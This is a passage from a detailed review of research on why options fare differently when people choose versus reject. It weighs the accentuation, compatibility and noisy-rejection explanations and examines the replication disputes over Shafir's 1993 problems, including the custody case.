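Chen had also run several choice experiments with these problems, and the choosing line was steeper in all but one. When Chen replotted the results against the new ratings, the slopes no longer had to add up to 2, but the patterns looked much the same. Chen also divided the problems into thirds by how attractive the enriched option was relative to the other option. The enriched option's sum of shares averaged 94 in the least attractive third, 98 in the middle and 104 in the most attractive. The compatibility account predicts a sum of at least 100 in all three.

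A regression in a 2021 replication also supports accentuation, but Yoon and Venkatraman note that its participants rated the options after deciding between them. The decision may therefore have influenced the ratings.

### How well it fits Shafir's problems

Ganzach now prefers accentuation to compatibility and argues that the two explain Shafir's original results equally well, because the enriched option was the more attractive one in each problem. But the enriched political candidate was not the more attractive one, since it lost whether people were choosing or rejecting, and it still did better when they were choosing.

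Accentuation correctly predicts the direction of the effects in the custody and vacation problems, but the effects are larger than expected from Wedell's data. The two slopes differ by 0.38, so if the lines cross at 50%, each percentage point of overall preference above 50% should widen the gap between the frames by 0.38 points.

| Problem | Overall preference for the enriched option | Gap expected from Wedell's slopes | Gap Shafir found |
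|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 54.5% | +2 points | +19 points |
| Vacation | 59.5% | +4 points | +15 points |
| Candidates | 14.5% | −13 points | +13 points |

The expected figure for the candidates is rough because it lies far outside the range of preferences that Wedell studied. Shafir's percentages are also imprecise, but even the lower end of the 95% interval for the custody gap, about 4 points, is above the expected 2 points. Even if the lines crossed at 40%, the expected gaps would still be only about 6 points for custody and 7 for vacation.

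Ganzach suggests reconciling the two accounts by treating them as separate processes that can operate together. The effect of compatibility would depend on how much an option's features vary, and the effect of accentuation on how good they are on average. In the logistic example, choosing would then both add something to *d* and multiply it. The choosing line would still be steeper, but it would cross the rejecting line below 50%, where the enriched option is somewhat less attractive than its rival. This mixture could produce Shafir's larger gaps. But Chen's averages show no sign of the extra boost for enriched options, since even the problems in the middle third had a sum slightly below 100.

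### Whether choosing needs more justification

There is much less evidence for the explanation than for the pattern itself. Neither Ganzach, Wedell nor Chen measured commitment or the need for justification. It is also not obvious that choosing should require more of either than rejecting does. Denying a parent custody seems to call for at least as much justification as awarding it.

Meloy and Russo (2004), in *Binary choice under instructions to select versus reject*, came closer to a direct test. They asked people to select or reject one of two options, and measured how certain people were of the decision and how far their ratings of the options' features were from the middle of the scale. Selecting produced more certainty and more extreme ratings when the options had only good features, as Wedell would expect, but rejecting produced more of both when the options had only bad features.

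If people felt a greater need to justify a choice, they should have shown the same difference with bad options. Meloy and Russo concluded that the difference depends on whether the task fits the options, as it does when people select a good option or reject a bad one. Certainty is only an indirect measure of commitment, though, and people may feel certain because a decision was easy. The finding also limits Wedell's rule, because it suggests that choosing sharpens the difference between two attractive options, while rejecting does so for two unattractive ones. This could explain the candidate result if voters disliked both candidates, but the plain candidate was designed to have little to dislike.

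Another approach is to make everyone justify their answers. If choosers magnify differences because they feel a need for reasons, then asking rejecters for reasons should make them do the same. Chen had 40 students think aloud about how and why they were deciding, and the slopes were almost equal, at 1.04 for choosing and 1.00 for rejecting. The justification account predicts this, but the evidence is weak. Because the slopes have to add up to about 2, we can't tell from them whether rejecters became more discriminating or choosers less so. The experimenter also corrected students who had misread the rejecting task, which could have closed the gap without any change in justification. Shafir had asked participants to write down their reasons in two of the original problems, and according to Chen, the effect was significant in only one.

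Justifying a choice also seems likely to take time. Chen gave one large online group a time limit and made another wait before answering. The first group averaged about 12 seconds per problem and the second about 31, but the gap between the slopes was similar (0.24 and 0.21). So if people do justify their choices, they do it quickly and without much deliberation.

Some of the indirect evidence is more favorable. Yoon and Venkatraman cite earlier research in which people showed a stronger preference for pleasurable goods over practical ones when rejecting than when choosing. This would happen if treats are harder to justify than necessities and choosing calls for more justification than rejecting. In Yoon and Venkatraman's own experiments, people later showed a stronger preference for products they had chosen than for products they had merely not rejected. The first experiment used 48 product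 categories with three similar items in each, so the result does not depend on enriched and plain options. The result fits the idea that choosing widens the gap between options, although they attribute it to more selective attention, not to justification.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Why would the selected and rejected be the same alternative option?* that there is no consensus in research on the standards people apply. Some researchers found stricter standards in choosing and attributed this to higher motivation, which is close to what Wedell proposed. Others found that people were less swayed by whether a problem mentioned gains or losses when they were rejecting, which suggests that they thought more carefully than when choosing.

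The same pattern could also arise without any extra need for justification in choosing. Laran and Wilcox (2011), in *Choice, Rejection, and Elaboration on Preference-Inconsistent Alternatives*, found that people who reject think more about the features of the option that goes against their preferences. If those features are appealing, the better option's lead would shrink when people reject, rather than grow when they choose. Chen's own explanation also places the cause in rejecting, which takes more effort and leaves people with less capacity to tell the options apart.

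## Rejecting is harder, so its answers are noisier

The two custody questions could produce different results even if jurors weighed each parent's good and bad points the same way under both, as long as they made more mistakes when rejecting. Chen developed this noisy-rejection account in a 2015 dissertation and published it with Robert Proctor in 2017. On this account, the extra effort of rejecting makes people distinguish less sharply between the options, and some mistakenly name the one they want to keep.

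### Answering the opposite question

Some of the mistakes are easy to see in four online samples, where Chen began with a practice question that had a right answer. One lottery was certain to win $60 and the other was certain to lose $60. About 1,200 people had to choose one, and 1.2% of them picked the loss. Of a similar number who had to reject one, 12.7% rejected the win. Neither lottery is enriched and nobody needs to weigh reasons, yet the winning lottery's sum of shares is 98.8 + 12.7 = 111.5.

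People who click at random should make this mistake equally often in both frames. Chen suggests that some participants assume they are supposed to pick what they like, because most surveys ask for that and people buy things more often than they return them. The reject question may also take more work to understand. In one of Shafir's 1993 groups, 59% reported rephrasing the reject question as a choose question, while 14% reported the opposite. Someone who rephrases "which do you reject?" as "which do I want?" has to remember to reverse the answer.

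The mistake was even more common in a laboratory session, where 12 of 20 students in the reject frame treated the first problem as a choice until the experimenter corrected them. None of the 20 in the choose frame made the opposite mistake. In the study that collected attractiveness ratings, a third of the people asked how likely they were to reject a guaranteed $60 answered 10 out of 10.

### How errors change the sum of shares

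Ganzach shows that noise in rejecting is enough to push the sum of shares away from 100. Suppose that 50 + *x* percent of people prefer option A to option B and that everyone answers correctly when choosing. When people reject, their answers move toward an even split by *r* points, so A's keep share is 50 + *x* − *r* and its reject share is 50 − *x* + *r*. The sums are then

A: (50 + *x*) + (50 − *x* + *r*) = 100 + *r*

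B: (50 − *x*) + (50 + *x* − *r*) = 100 − *r*.

The preferred option gets the higher sum whether or not it is enriched. Ganzach therefore recommends an experiment with options that differ in attractiveness but not in how much their features vary.

This derivation does not determine the size of *r*. The simplest way to calculate it is to assume that some rejecters answer the wrong question and everyone else answers correctly. Let *c* be A's choose share, written as a fraction, and let *e* be the fraction of rejecters who name the option they would choose. A's reject share is then

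(1 − *e*)(1 − *c*) + *ec* = (1 − *c*) + (2*c* − 1)*e*.

If 75% of people choose A and a fifth of rejecters answer the wrong question, A's reject share is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35, or 35%. A's choose and reject shares then add up to 110%. The table shows the results for other choose shares at the same error rate.

| Choose share | Reject share | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 90 |
| 50% | 50% | 100 |
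| 60% | 44% | 104 |
| 75% | 35% | 110 |
| 90% | 26% | 116 |

The sum keeps rising as the option becomes more popular, but in the logistic version of accentuation the gap eventually shrinks again. Wrong answers therefore explain a large gap more easily than magnified differences do when the options are a certain win and a certain loss.

Guessing has a weaker effect. If a fifth of rejecters guessed at random, the option with a 75% choose share would have a 30% reject share, for a sum of 105. Errors in choosing would lower this option's sum, and equal error rates in the two frames would leave it at 100.

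If fewer than half of rejecters answer the wrong question, the same option wins in both frames, so these errors cannot produce a double majority in a large sample. They also cannot explain the sum of 113 for Shafir's unpopular enriched candidate.

### Chen's experiments

In the choice experiments, Chen used Wedell's 26 problems and the four pairs of lotteries, and calculated slopes the way Wedell did. If a fraction *e* of rejecters answer the wrong question and choosers make no mistakes, the slope is 1/(1 − *e*) for choosing and (1 − 2*e*)/(1 − *e*) for rejecting. If *e* is 0.2, the slopes are 1.25 for choosing and 0.75 for rejecting.

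| Experiment | Participants | Choosing slope | Rejecting slope | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain online version | 250 students | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 2. Thinking aloud | 40 students | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 3A. Task stressed | 604 online workers | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 3B. Task stressed | 601 students | 1.18 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 5. Eye-tracking | 48 students | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 6. Time limit | 606 online workers | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
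| 7. Forced wait | 600 online workers | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The missing fourth experiment is the rating study. The online workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay.

The first experiment used plain instructions and produced the largest gap. If nothing else caused that gap, about 23% of rejecters must have answered the wrong question. Many participants were also inattentive. Chen discarded about a quarter of the answers for implausible response times, such as times too short to read both options.

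In the second experiment, students thought aloud and the gap almost vanished. The question still affected what they talked about. They mentioned an option's good features in about 16 of the 30 problems in either frame, but they mentioned its bad features in 11.8 problems when rejecting and 9.5 when choosing. The compatibility account predicts this extra attention to drawbacks when rejecting, but it also predicts extra attention to advantages when choosing, which did not appear. With only 20 students in each frame, however, the estimate of the gap is imprecise. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.4, which includes most of the gaps in the later experiments.

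The gap may have closed because speaking made the students deliberate more, as one of them said, or because the experimenter corrected them. In the third experiment, Chen therefore tried to reduce confusion about the task. The instructions put "choose" or "reject" in bold red type, and each person answered only 15 problems. Anyone who got the practice question wrong saw a warning, and at the end Chen asked people what the task had been.

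Students from the same pool as in the first experiment now had a gap of 0.35 instead of 0.61, and the online workers had a gap of 0.14, so confusion about the task probably caused a good part of the original effect. Chen concludes that confusion cannot have caused all of the effect, because the gap remained after the changes and only a few people failed the final question. But someone who knew the task at the end could still have mistaken it on some of the problems.

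The eye-tracking experiment is better evidence that confusion isn't the only cause of the gap. The students worked silently in a laboratory, with the practice question and reminders from the experimenter, yet the gap was 0.40. This suggests that speaking, not just the corrections, reduced the gap in the second experiment.

### Signs of effort

Chen's eye-tracking data did not fit the other two accounts well and showed neither of the patterns expected under them. If compatibility directs attention, people should look more at good features when choosing and more at bad features when rejecting. If choosing makes people look for differences, they should look back and forth between the two options on the same feature more often when choosing than when rejecting.

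The main difference was how long the eyes rested on one spot, which researchers use as a measure of mental effort. The average was 217 milliseconds when rejecting and 211 when choosing, and most of the difference came from the enriched option. But people spent about 6.1 seconds on each option in both frames. Chen also treated the 30 problems, rather than the 48 students, as the units in the statistical test. People differ in how long their eyes rest on a spot, so the 6-millisecond difference could just mean that one group happened to have more students whose eyes rest longer.

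The response times have the same weakness. Rejecters took longer in the first experiment (27.9 seconds per problem against 25.2 for choosers), when thinking aloud (51.0 against 44.9) and in the first online-worker sample (25.6 against 23.0). Students who saw the stressed instructions took about equally long in both frames. Rejecters were not consistently less confident either. They gave lower confidence ratings than choosers in the two online student samples, but higher ones when thinking aloud and in the first online-worker sample.

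The experiments with time limits and forced waits fit less well with the idea that rejecting uses up mental capacity. If understanding the question leaves too little capacity for comparing the options, a time limit should widen the gap and a long wait should narrow it. But neither gap differed reliably from the one among online workers with no time constraint. Chen infers that the process is relatively automatic. The results would also fit with some people answering the wrong question, since people who think they have understood a question have no reason to reread it, even with extra time.

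The rating study also found no sign that rejecting is noisier. If people who rated how likely they were to reject an option had distinguished less between options, their ratings of the enriched and plain options should have been closer together than those of people who rated how likely they were to choose. Chen found no reliable difference in that direction, though by then everyone who had misread the practice question had received a warning.

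Rejecting may also be harder only with some options. Chen describes research by Nagpal and Krishnamurthy in which people chose faster and more easily when the options were attractive, but rejected faster and more easily when they were unattractive. The noise in rejecting could therefore be smaller when every option is bad. Extra effort also doesn't necessarily mean that people have less capacity for the decision. Laran and Wilcox found that rejecters thought more, which could also lengthen their response times.

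### The written reasons from 1993

In *Choosing versus rejecting*, Shafir used people's written reasons in two problems to check whether they had misread the task. Of the 244 people who gave reasons, 9% gave ones judged inconsistent with the task. For example, a person who rejects a vacation spot because it has gorgeous beaches has probably answered the wrong question. Removing these people changed little. The enriched option's sums were then 107 and 113, though the 107 was not significantly above 100.

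The sum of 113 is evidence that obvious misreading was not the only cause. But the formula implies that removing the inconsistent answers could not have changed the sums much. Suppose the 9% who answered inconsistently were all in the reject frame, and that this frame had half the sample, so they made up about 18% of rejecters. If 65% of people chose the enriched option, their mistakes would have raised its sum by only 0.3 × 18, or about 5 points. At 55%, they would have raised it by less than 2 points.

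Written reasons also reveal only some kinds of error. Someone who understands the question but compares the options carelessly can still give a reason that fits their answer. And if speaking aloud makes people more careful, writing may too, in which case the check would underestimate how often people make mistakes when they don't have to explain themselves.

### More variable preferences

If rejecting is noisier, people's answers should differ more from one another in the reject frame. Greenacre (2016) tested this in *Mean and Variability Effects in Decision Framing*, using ordinary products that were not designed to be enriched or plain. In the first study, 102 online workers compared either eight airline flights or eight car rentals in all 28 possible pairs. They went through the pairs twice, once choosing and once rejecting, and half did the rejecting first.

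Each product appeared in seven pairs, so a person could favor it from zero to seven times. When rejecting rather than choosing, people tended to favor the best-liked products less often and the least-liked ones more often, as both accentuation and noisy rejection predict. People also differed more in how often they favored a product, but only for products near the top or bottom of the ranking. For flights, these were the three most popular and the three least popular.

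Greenacre had expected more variability for every product and calls this pattern surprising. But a few people who consistently answered the wrong question would produce it. Suppose everyone favors the best flight in six of its seven pairs, but one person in ten answers backwards throughout the reject task. That person appears to favor it in only one pair. The average count falls from 6 to 5.5, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, rises from 0 to 1.5. For a flight that people favor about half the time, backward answers give about the same count as correct ones, so neither number changes much.

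A second study with 30 students and an eye tracker found no sign that people looked at different information when choosing and when rejecting. They spent 14.4% of their time on prices when choosing and 14.8% when rejecting, and the figures for luggage, food and flight time were just as close. Greenacre then tested whether people are less used to rejecting. Of 200 online workers, half first completed an extra round of rejecting flights. The usual differences between choosing and rejecting appeared in the group without this practice, but most of these differences disappeared in the group with it, both in average preferences and in variability.

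Practice with a different product did not remove the effect. In a study of 400 people, half practiced rejecting car rentals before moving on to flights. People favored the best flight less often when rejecting than when choosing, by 1.2 times out of seven without the practice and 0.8 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Misreading alone does not easily explain this result, because someone who has learned to follow the reject instruction with cars should be able to follow it with flights.

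Rejecting the same flights twice may instead have helped people work out which ones they liked. To separate this from practice at rejecting, the last study used backpacks, and the 100 people who practiced did so with backpacks that differed in color and other details from those in the main task. The differences between choosing and rejecting again disappeared after practice. But they were small even without practice, at about 0.4 out of seven comparisons for the most and least popular backpacks, and people could still have learned during practice how much they cared about price or weight.

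## Whether the effect replicates

The first published rerun of one of Shafir's problems appeared in 2018, 25 years after the original. It did not reproduce his result, and researchers have since written five more papers about why. They mostly agree on the results but disagree about whether problems written around 1990 can still test the idea.

### One problem, many countries

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate 28 published findings from psychology, using methods that reviewers had checked in advance. They tested 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the samples received each experiment, so probably seven or eight thousand people answered the custody problem, compared with 170 in the original study. By the usual test of statistical significance, 15 of the 28 findings replicated.

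The custody result did not replicate. The open-science group FORRT quotes the replication's conclusion in the entry for *Choosing versus rejecting* in its online atlas of replications. The effect was small and ran in the opposite direction, so Parent B did slightly worse when people were awarding custody than when they were denying it. The researchers judged this incompatible with the idea that people give negative features more weight when rejecting. Ganzach notes that only three of the 28 effects reversed, and that this was by far the strongest reversal.

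Shafir replied the same year in a commentary, *The workings of choosing and rejecting*. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) summarizes his objections: the project had tested only one of the eight problems, people's feelings about the parents' features might have changed since the original study, and the survey had always listed the parents in the same order.

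The order in which the parents are described could affect the result. Suppose a few people name whichever parent they read about first, whatever the question. If Parent A always comes first, these people add to both A's award share and A's deny share, and the sum of Parent B's two shares falls below 100. Three such people in every hundred would lower it to 97, which could be mistaken for a small reversal of the effect.

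The objection about changed feelings is harder to assess. Klein and colleagues found that results varied little between laboratory and online samples, or between Western and less Western cultures. If people's feelings about work travel or an active social life affect the result, one might expect it to differ between countries. But this finding describes the 28 effects as a group, and all the samples were collected within the same few years. If attitudes had changed in most of these countries since the early 1990s, comparing countries wouldn't reveal the change.

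Shafir also considered accentuation a plausible explanation for the failure. If people now liked Parent B less than Parent A, the choose frame would magnify that difference and produce the reversal. Shafir added that unpublished studies with Nathan Cheek had easily produced both the original pattern and the one that Wedell's account predicts.

### All eight problems

Chandrashekar and colleagues ran their replication before they learned of the Many Labs project. They addressed two of Shafir's objections by including all eight problems and varying the order of the options. They registered their plan before collecting data and recruited 1,026 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their target was 1,092, enough for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest of the original effects.

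According to *Supplementary Materials for Accentuation and compatibility*, 514 people answered online in the choose frame and 512 in the reject frame. The wording came from the 1993 paper. In that study, American undergraduates answered two or three problems on paper, separated by unrelated tasks. The online participants answered all eight problems in random order with nothing in between, and after each decision rated every option from 0 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

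The table shows the results for the enriched option. The last column gives the replicators' own verdict.

| Problem | Sum in 1993 | Choose share, 2021 | Reject share, 2021 | Sum in 2021 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 119 | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8 | No effect |
| Vacation | 115 | 44.4% | 51.4% | 95.8 | No effect |
| Courses | 110 | 54.5% | 40.6% | 95.1 | No effect |
| First pair of lotteries | 125 | 81.7% | 31.3% | 113.0 | Replicated |
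| Second pair of lotteries | 117 | 85.2% | 33.4% | 118.6 | Replicated |
| Ice cream | 117 | 56.4% | 46.9% | 103.3 | No effect |
| Candidates | 113 | 9.3% | 70.9% | 80.2 | Reversed |
| Three lotteries | 117 | 68.1% | 21.8% | 89.9 | Reversed |

Chandrashekar and colleagues tested the effect in two ways. They checked whether the enriched option received more than half of all answers, and they compared its choose share with its keep share. They measured effect size with Cohen's *d*, for which 0.2 counts as small. Across the eight problems, the original effects averaged 0.32 on the first test and 0.38 on the second. In the replication, both averages were −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.03.

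In the custody problem, Parent B gained 1.8 points in the choose frame, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +8. That interval is consistent with a small effect but not with one close to the original 19 points. The survey varied the order of the parents, so Many Labs 2's fixed order cannot be the only reason the effect failed to appear there. The fixed order could still have turned a null result into a small reversal.

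The results for individual problems are more informative than the overall average, which is near zero because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. The enriched option gained 13 and 19 points in the two lottery pairs and lost 20 in the candidate problem. Chance would very rarely produce gaps that large in groups of about 500.

In both pairs that replicated, the enriched lottery was much the better bet. In one pair, the enriched lottery offered an 80% chance to win $150 and a 20% chance to lose $10, while the plain one offered a 50% chance to win $50 and otherwise nothing. On average, the enriched lottery pays $118 and the plain one $25. In the other pair, the averages are $58 and $10. The compatibility, accentuation and noisy-rejection accounts all predict a sum above 100 for an enriched option this attractive, so these replications confirm that choosing and rejecting differ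 but don't show why.

### The problem with three lotteries

The second reversal, in the three-lottery problem, is probably a counting mistake. People in the reject frame each rejected two of the three lotteries, one at a time, so the percentages who rejected each lottery should add up to 200%. The printed figures are 41.3%, 36.9% and 21.8%, which add up to 100%.

They make sense as shares of all 1,024 rejections (2 × 512). The enriched lottery would then account for about 223 rejections. If nobody could reject the same lottery twice, 223 of the 512 people gave it up, or 43.6%. Its sum of shares is then

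68.1 + 43.6 = 111.7,

instead of 89.9.

The printed test statistics support this reading. For the first test, Chandrashekar and colleagues give the formula

*z* = (*p* − 0.5) / √(0.25 / *n*),

where *p* is the enriched option's share of all answers and *n* is the number of answers. About 350 people chose the enriched lottery, so with the 223 rejections it received 573 of 1,538 answers, or 37.3%. That gives *z* = −10.0, exactly the printed value. If each person had counted only once, *n* would be 1,026 and *z* would be about −3.2. The printed effect size of −0.53 also requires 1,538 answers.

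But with three options and two answers from each rejecter, the right benchmark is a third, not 50%. Suppose the two frames were perfect mirror images and a share *c* of people wanted the enriched lottery. In two groups of about 513, it would receive 513 × *c* choices and 513 × (1 − *c*) rejections. These add up to 513, a third of the 1,538 answers, however popular the lottery was. It actually received more than a third.

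The second test has the same problem. It apparently compared the 68.1% of people who chose the enriched lottery with the 78.2% of rejections that went to other lotteries, which gives a *z* of about −4.3, again matching the printed value. It should have compared the 68.1% with the 56.4% of people who kept the enriched lottery, which gives a *z* of about +3.9. Unless the survey let people give up the same lottery twice, the reported reversal is an effect in Shafir's original direction.

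This correction helps the original finding only a little. The effect size for the problem changes from −0.22 to about +0.24 on the second test, which raises the average over the eight problems from −0.01 to about 0.05, compared with the original average of 0.38. But the correction does change the count of results, to three that match the original, four with no clear effect and one reversal.

It also removes the puzzle of why the three-lottery problem failed to replicate. Ganzach suggested that the problem was more complex, which made rejecting noisier and accentuation stronger. That would not explain the failure, because the enriched lottery was the most popular of the three, so stronger accentuation should have raised its sum.

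### Magnified differences or wrong answers

Chandrashekar and colleagues used Wedell's method to test accentuation in the seven problems with two options. The enriched options' popularity, measured as the average of their choose and keep shares, ranged from 19% for the candidate to 76% for the best lottery. In a regression, popularity mattered more in one frame than in the other, and they concluded that the results favored accentuation.

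The printed regression table seems to have the labels for choosing and rejecting swapped. As printed, the line is steeper for rejecting, which would contradict accentuation. But for an option with 19% popularity, the line labeled "reject" gives just under 10%, close to the candidate's *choose* share of 9.3%, and the line labeled "choose" gives 29%, which is the candidate's *keep* share. With the labels corrected, the choosing line is 2.3 times as steep as the rejecting line on the regression's logarithmic scale, so the conclusion still holds.

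The lines cross at a popularity of about 54%. If compatibility had given enriched options an extra boost in the choose frame, they should have crossed below 50%. So there is no sign of such a boost, though seven problems are too few to locate the crossing point precisely.

A second regression used each person's own ratings instead of the group percentages. With the same correction, each extra point in favor of the enriched option multiplied the odds of favoring it by about 2.7 in the choose frame and 1.6 in the reject frame. Using ratings avoids measuring both popularity and preference with the same answers, although people gave their ratings after deciding.

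Nearly the same results could arise if some people asked to reject an option mistakenly named the one they would choose. A single error rate of 24% fits the seven problems best under the earlier formula for such mistakes.

| Problem | Sum found | Sum expected with 24% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | 101.8 | 102.1 |
| Vacation | 95.8 | 97.3 |
| Courses | 95.1 | 102.2 |
| First pair of lotteries | 113.0 | 115.2 |
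| Second pair of lotteries | 118.6 | 116.9 |
| Ice cream | 103.3 | 103.1 |
| Candidates | 80.2 | 80.5 |

Only the course problem is far off. Multiplying the difference between the options by about 2.3 fits the percentages almost as well, so we can't use them to decide between the two explanations.

The ratings offer a way to tell them apart. If people see less difference between the options when rejecting, rejecters' ratings should be closer together than choosers'. In the first pair of lotteries, Chandrashekar and colleagues found that choosers rated the enriched lottery 0.39 points above the plain one, while rejecters rated it 0.57 points above. Yet 31% of rejecters rejected the enriched lottery, while only 18% of choosers chose the plain one. For the candidates, the gap was slightly smaller among rejecters (1.52 points against 1.78), as accentuation predicts. In the other five problems,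 the two groups' gaps differed by less than 0.1 points.

Rejecters thus seem to have judged the options much as choosers did but named the worse one less reliably. This fits the explanation based on wrong answers better than the one based on magnified differences. It isn't decisive, because people rated the options on a separate page, and any magnification could have worn off by then.

An error rate of 24% is high but plausible. In Chen's online samples, about 13% of rejecters turned down a guaranteed $60 win, and Chen's first student experiment implied an error rate of about 23%. Some of the errors may have been guesses, though guesses shift the percentages less than misreadings do. The candidate problem was especially easy to misread. Even in the reject frame, the text ended by saying that the reader was trying to decide whom to vote for, and the question then asked whom they would "not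 vote for."

Changed attitudes cannot easily explain the candidate result. The enriched candidate had bragged about his promiscuity and refused to disclose his tax records. If voters had become less tolerant of this since 1993, he should have done worse both when people were asked whom to choose and when they were asked whom to reject. The share who chose him did fall, from 21% to 9%, but the share who kept him when asked to reject a candidate rose from 8% to 29%.

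The type of participant could matter instead. Ganzach argues that Mechanical Turk workers put less effort into experiments than Princeton students and probably have weaker verbal skills, so they would make more errors when rejecting. This would explain why accentuation dominated in the replication. But Chen gave the same stressed instructions to online workers and to students at another university, and the gap between the slopes was larger among the students. So whether participants are students or online workers does not reliably predict how noisy their rejections will be.

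### What people now think of the two parents

In January 2024, Shafir and Cheek published a reply to the replication. They argued that rerunning an old problem word for word can test something different from the original, because the theory concerns how people feel about the features, not the wording. They compared it with the experiment on famous names. In the 1990s, Ronald Reagan was far more familiar to Americans than John Major, but a researcher who used the same names decades later would no longer be comparing a well-known person with an obscure one. Compatibility predicts that the later experiment would fail.

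To find out how people now feel about the parents in the custody problem, Shafir and Cheek asked 172 online workers to rate each of the parents' features from −5 (highly negative) to +5 (highly positive). In a second survey, 164 people rated further features.

| Parent A | Rating | Parent B | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | +1.24 | Above-average income | +2.78 |
| Average health | +1.74 | Very close to the child | +4.24 |
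| Average working hours | +2.03 | Extremely active social life | −0.44 |
| Reasonable rapport with the child | +2.42 | Lots of work-related travel | −1.85 |
| Relatively stable social life | +2.62 | Minor health problems | −0.19 |

People rated all five of Parent A's features as good, although Parent A was meant to be neutral. Those ratings add up to about +10, while Parent B's two advantages add up to +7 and the three drawbacks to −2.5. Adding ratings is crude, since a juror may care far more about closeness to the child than about income. Still, someone who looks for advantages when awarding custody can find plenty in either parent.

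This could explain why the effect disappeared in the custody problem, but it is less clear that it could explain a reversal. Parent B still has the larger drawbacks, so under the simple compatibility formula, giving drawbacks more weight in the reject frame should still put Parent B's sum at 100 or above. A reversal would require something more, such as choosers giving all advantages extra weight and thereby widening Parent A's lead.

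The ratings can also change quickly. In late 2017, Shafir and Cheek found that people rated frequent work travel as neutral. By the fall of 2022, people rated it as negative again, possibly because the pandemic had made remote work common.

Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new versions of the custody problem. In one, they replaced most of the features. The new plain parent was not great at telling jokes, traveled occasionally, had mild dietary restrictions and minor bouts of insomnia, and had not finished college. The new enriched parent had a fairly close relationship with the child, an above-average income and light working hours, but had a couple of drinks almost every night and was not very strict about household rules.

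In the other version, they kept the original Parent B and changed only Parent A. Parent A still had average income and health, but instead of average working hours, reasonable rapport and a stable social life, this parent occasionally traveled and went out for a drink or two with friends, and was not very strict about household rules. The table compares both versions with the direct replication.

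| Version | People | Award to Parent B | Deny to Parent B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 1,026 | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8 |
| Both parents revised, Shafir and Cheek | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128 |
| Only Parent A revised, Shafir and Cheek | 564 | 67% | 52% | 119 |

Both effects are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the gap between the frames is about 20 to 36 points in the first new version and about 11 to 27 in the second. Shafir and Cheek registered both experiments in advance and recruited 600 people for each through Prolific, another website for paid research participants. As planned, they excluded people who failed an attention check or did not confirm that they had answered seriously.

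The first new version also provides better evidence of a double majority than the original problem did. If opinion had been evenly divided, a split as uneven as 57 to 43 among 280 people would occur only about once in 50 experiments. The 52% in the second new version is too close to an even split to add to this evidence. Neither magnified differences nor occasional wrong answers can produce a double majority, in which most people choose an option when asked to choose and most people reject it when asked to reject.

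The second version is more informative about changed feelings because it uses the description of Parent B that failed to produce the effect in the direct replication. With a less appealing Parent A, Parent B's choose share was 67% instead of 54%, but its keep share was 48% instead of 52.5%. If popularity were all that mattered, a weaker rival should have raised both shares. However, the comparison is between different groups on different websites, and the drop in the keep share could be due to chance.

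Shafir and Cheek also doubt the replicators' evidence for accentuation, since it came from the same outdated problems. This criticism is weaker, because testing accentuation requires options that differ in attractiveness to the participants. The replicators measured attractiveness in their own sample, so it doesn't matter here whether Parent A was neutral in 1993.

### The replicators' reply

Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025) replied on behalf of the original team in *On the process and value of direct close replications*. They pointed out that they had concluded that Shafir's problems did not consistently support the effect, and had never claimed that it did not exist. They had recommended that researchers directly rerun other experiments on compatibility, or develop new materials, before building further on the idea. They also objected that Shafir and Cheek's new experiments covered only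 one of the eight problems.

The missing ratings from 1993 are a more serious problem. Chandrashekar and Feldman ask, "Changed how and from what?" Shafir and Cheek acknowledge that they no longer have the original ratings and have lost some from 2017. The 1993 paper reported only a simpler check, in which at least 85% of 26 people said that the enriched option gave more reasons both for and against it. So the 2022 survey is good evidence that Parent A's features are attractive now, but no one can verify that they used to be neutral. Students in 1993 may also have found reasonable rapport with a child attractive.

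Chandrashekar and Feldman also note that the rules for selecting features were not registered in advance, and the reported cutoffs support this. Shafir and Cheek describe the first new enriched parent as having three features rated 2.23 or higher and two rated −0.92 or lower. These are the ratings of the weakest advantage and the mildest drawback they picked, so the cutoffs describe the chosen features but did not determine the choice. This does not undermine the results, because Shafir and Cheek fixed the descriptions before asking anyone to award or deny custody. But other researchers could not use the cutoffs to decide whether a new problem is a fair test.

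This raises a concern about falsifiability, because no failure could count against the effect if its defenders can attribute every failure to changed feelings. Chandrashekar and Feldman add that an effect has limited practical use if it appears only after researchers carefully adjust the materials. They also find it odd that Shafir and Cheek reran the original wording themselves if such reruns have so little value. That 2021 rerun also failed to produce the 1993 results.

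Ratings can make the claim easier to test if researchers decide in advance how to use them. They could rate a large set of features, use a fixed formula to build enriched and plain options for many different problems, and register the prediction that the enriched options' choice and rejection rates will sum to more than 100%. Researchers could not then blame a failure on outdated features. The two new custody experiments partly met this standard, since either could have failed.

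The replicators also question how often old materials go out of date. Their team has repeated more than 120 findings, mostly with the original wording, and reports a success rate above 60%. One success was a 1997 study by Shafir, Peter Diamond and Amos Tversky on the money illusion, people's tendency to think about sums of money without adjusting for inflation. It replicated with its original dollar amounts, and later in Brazil in Portuguese, so old materials can still work. But the money illusion does not depend on whether people think average working hours are good or neutral in a parent, so its replication is weak evidence about the custody problem.

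Shafir and Cheek recommend that replicators work with the original authors to update materials. Chandrashekar and Feldman reply that this has not helped much elsewhere. In the Many Labs 5 project, researchers revised ten replications after the original authors had criticized the designs, and the effects were about the same size as before. Chandrashekar and Feldman would prefer original authors to publish everything others need to repeat the work.

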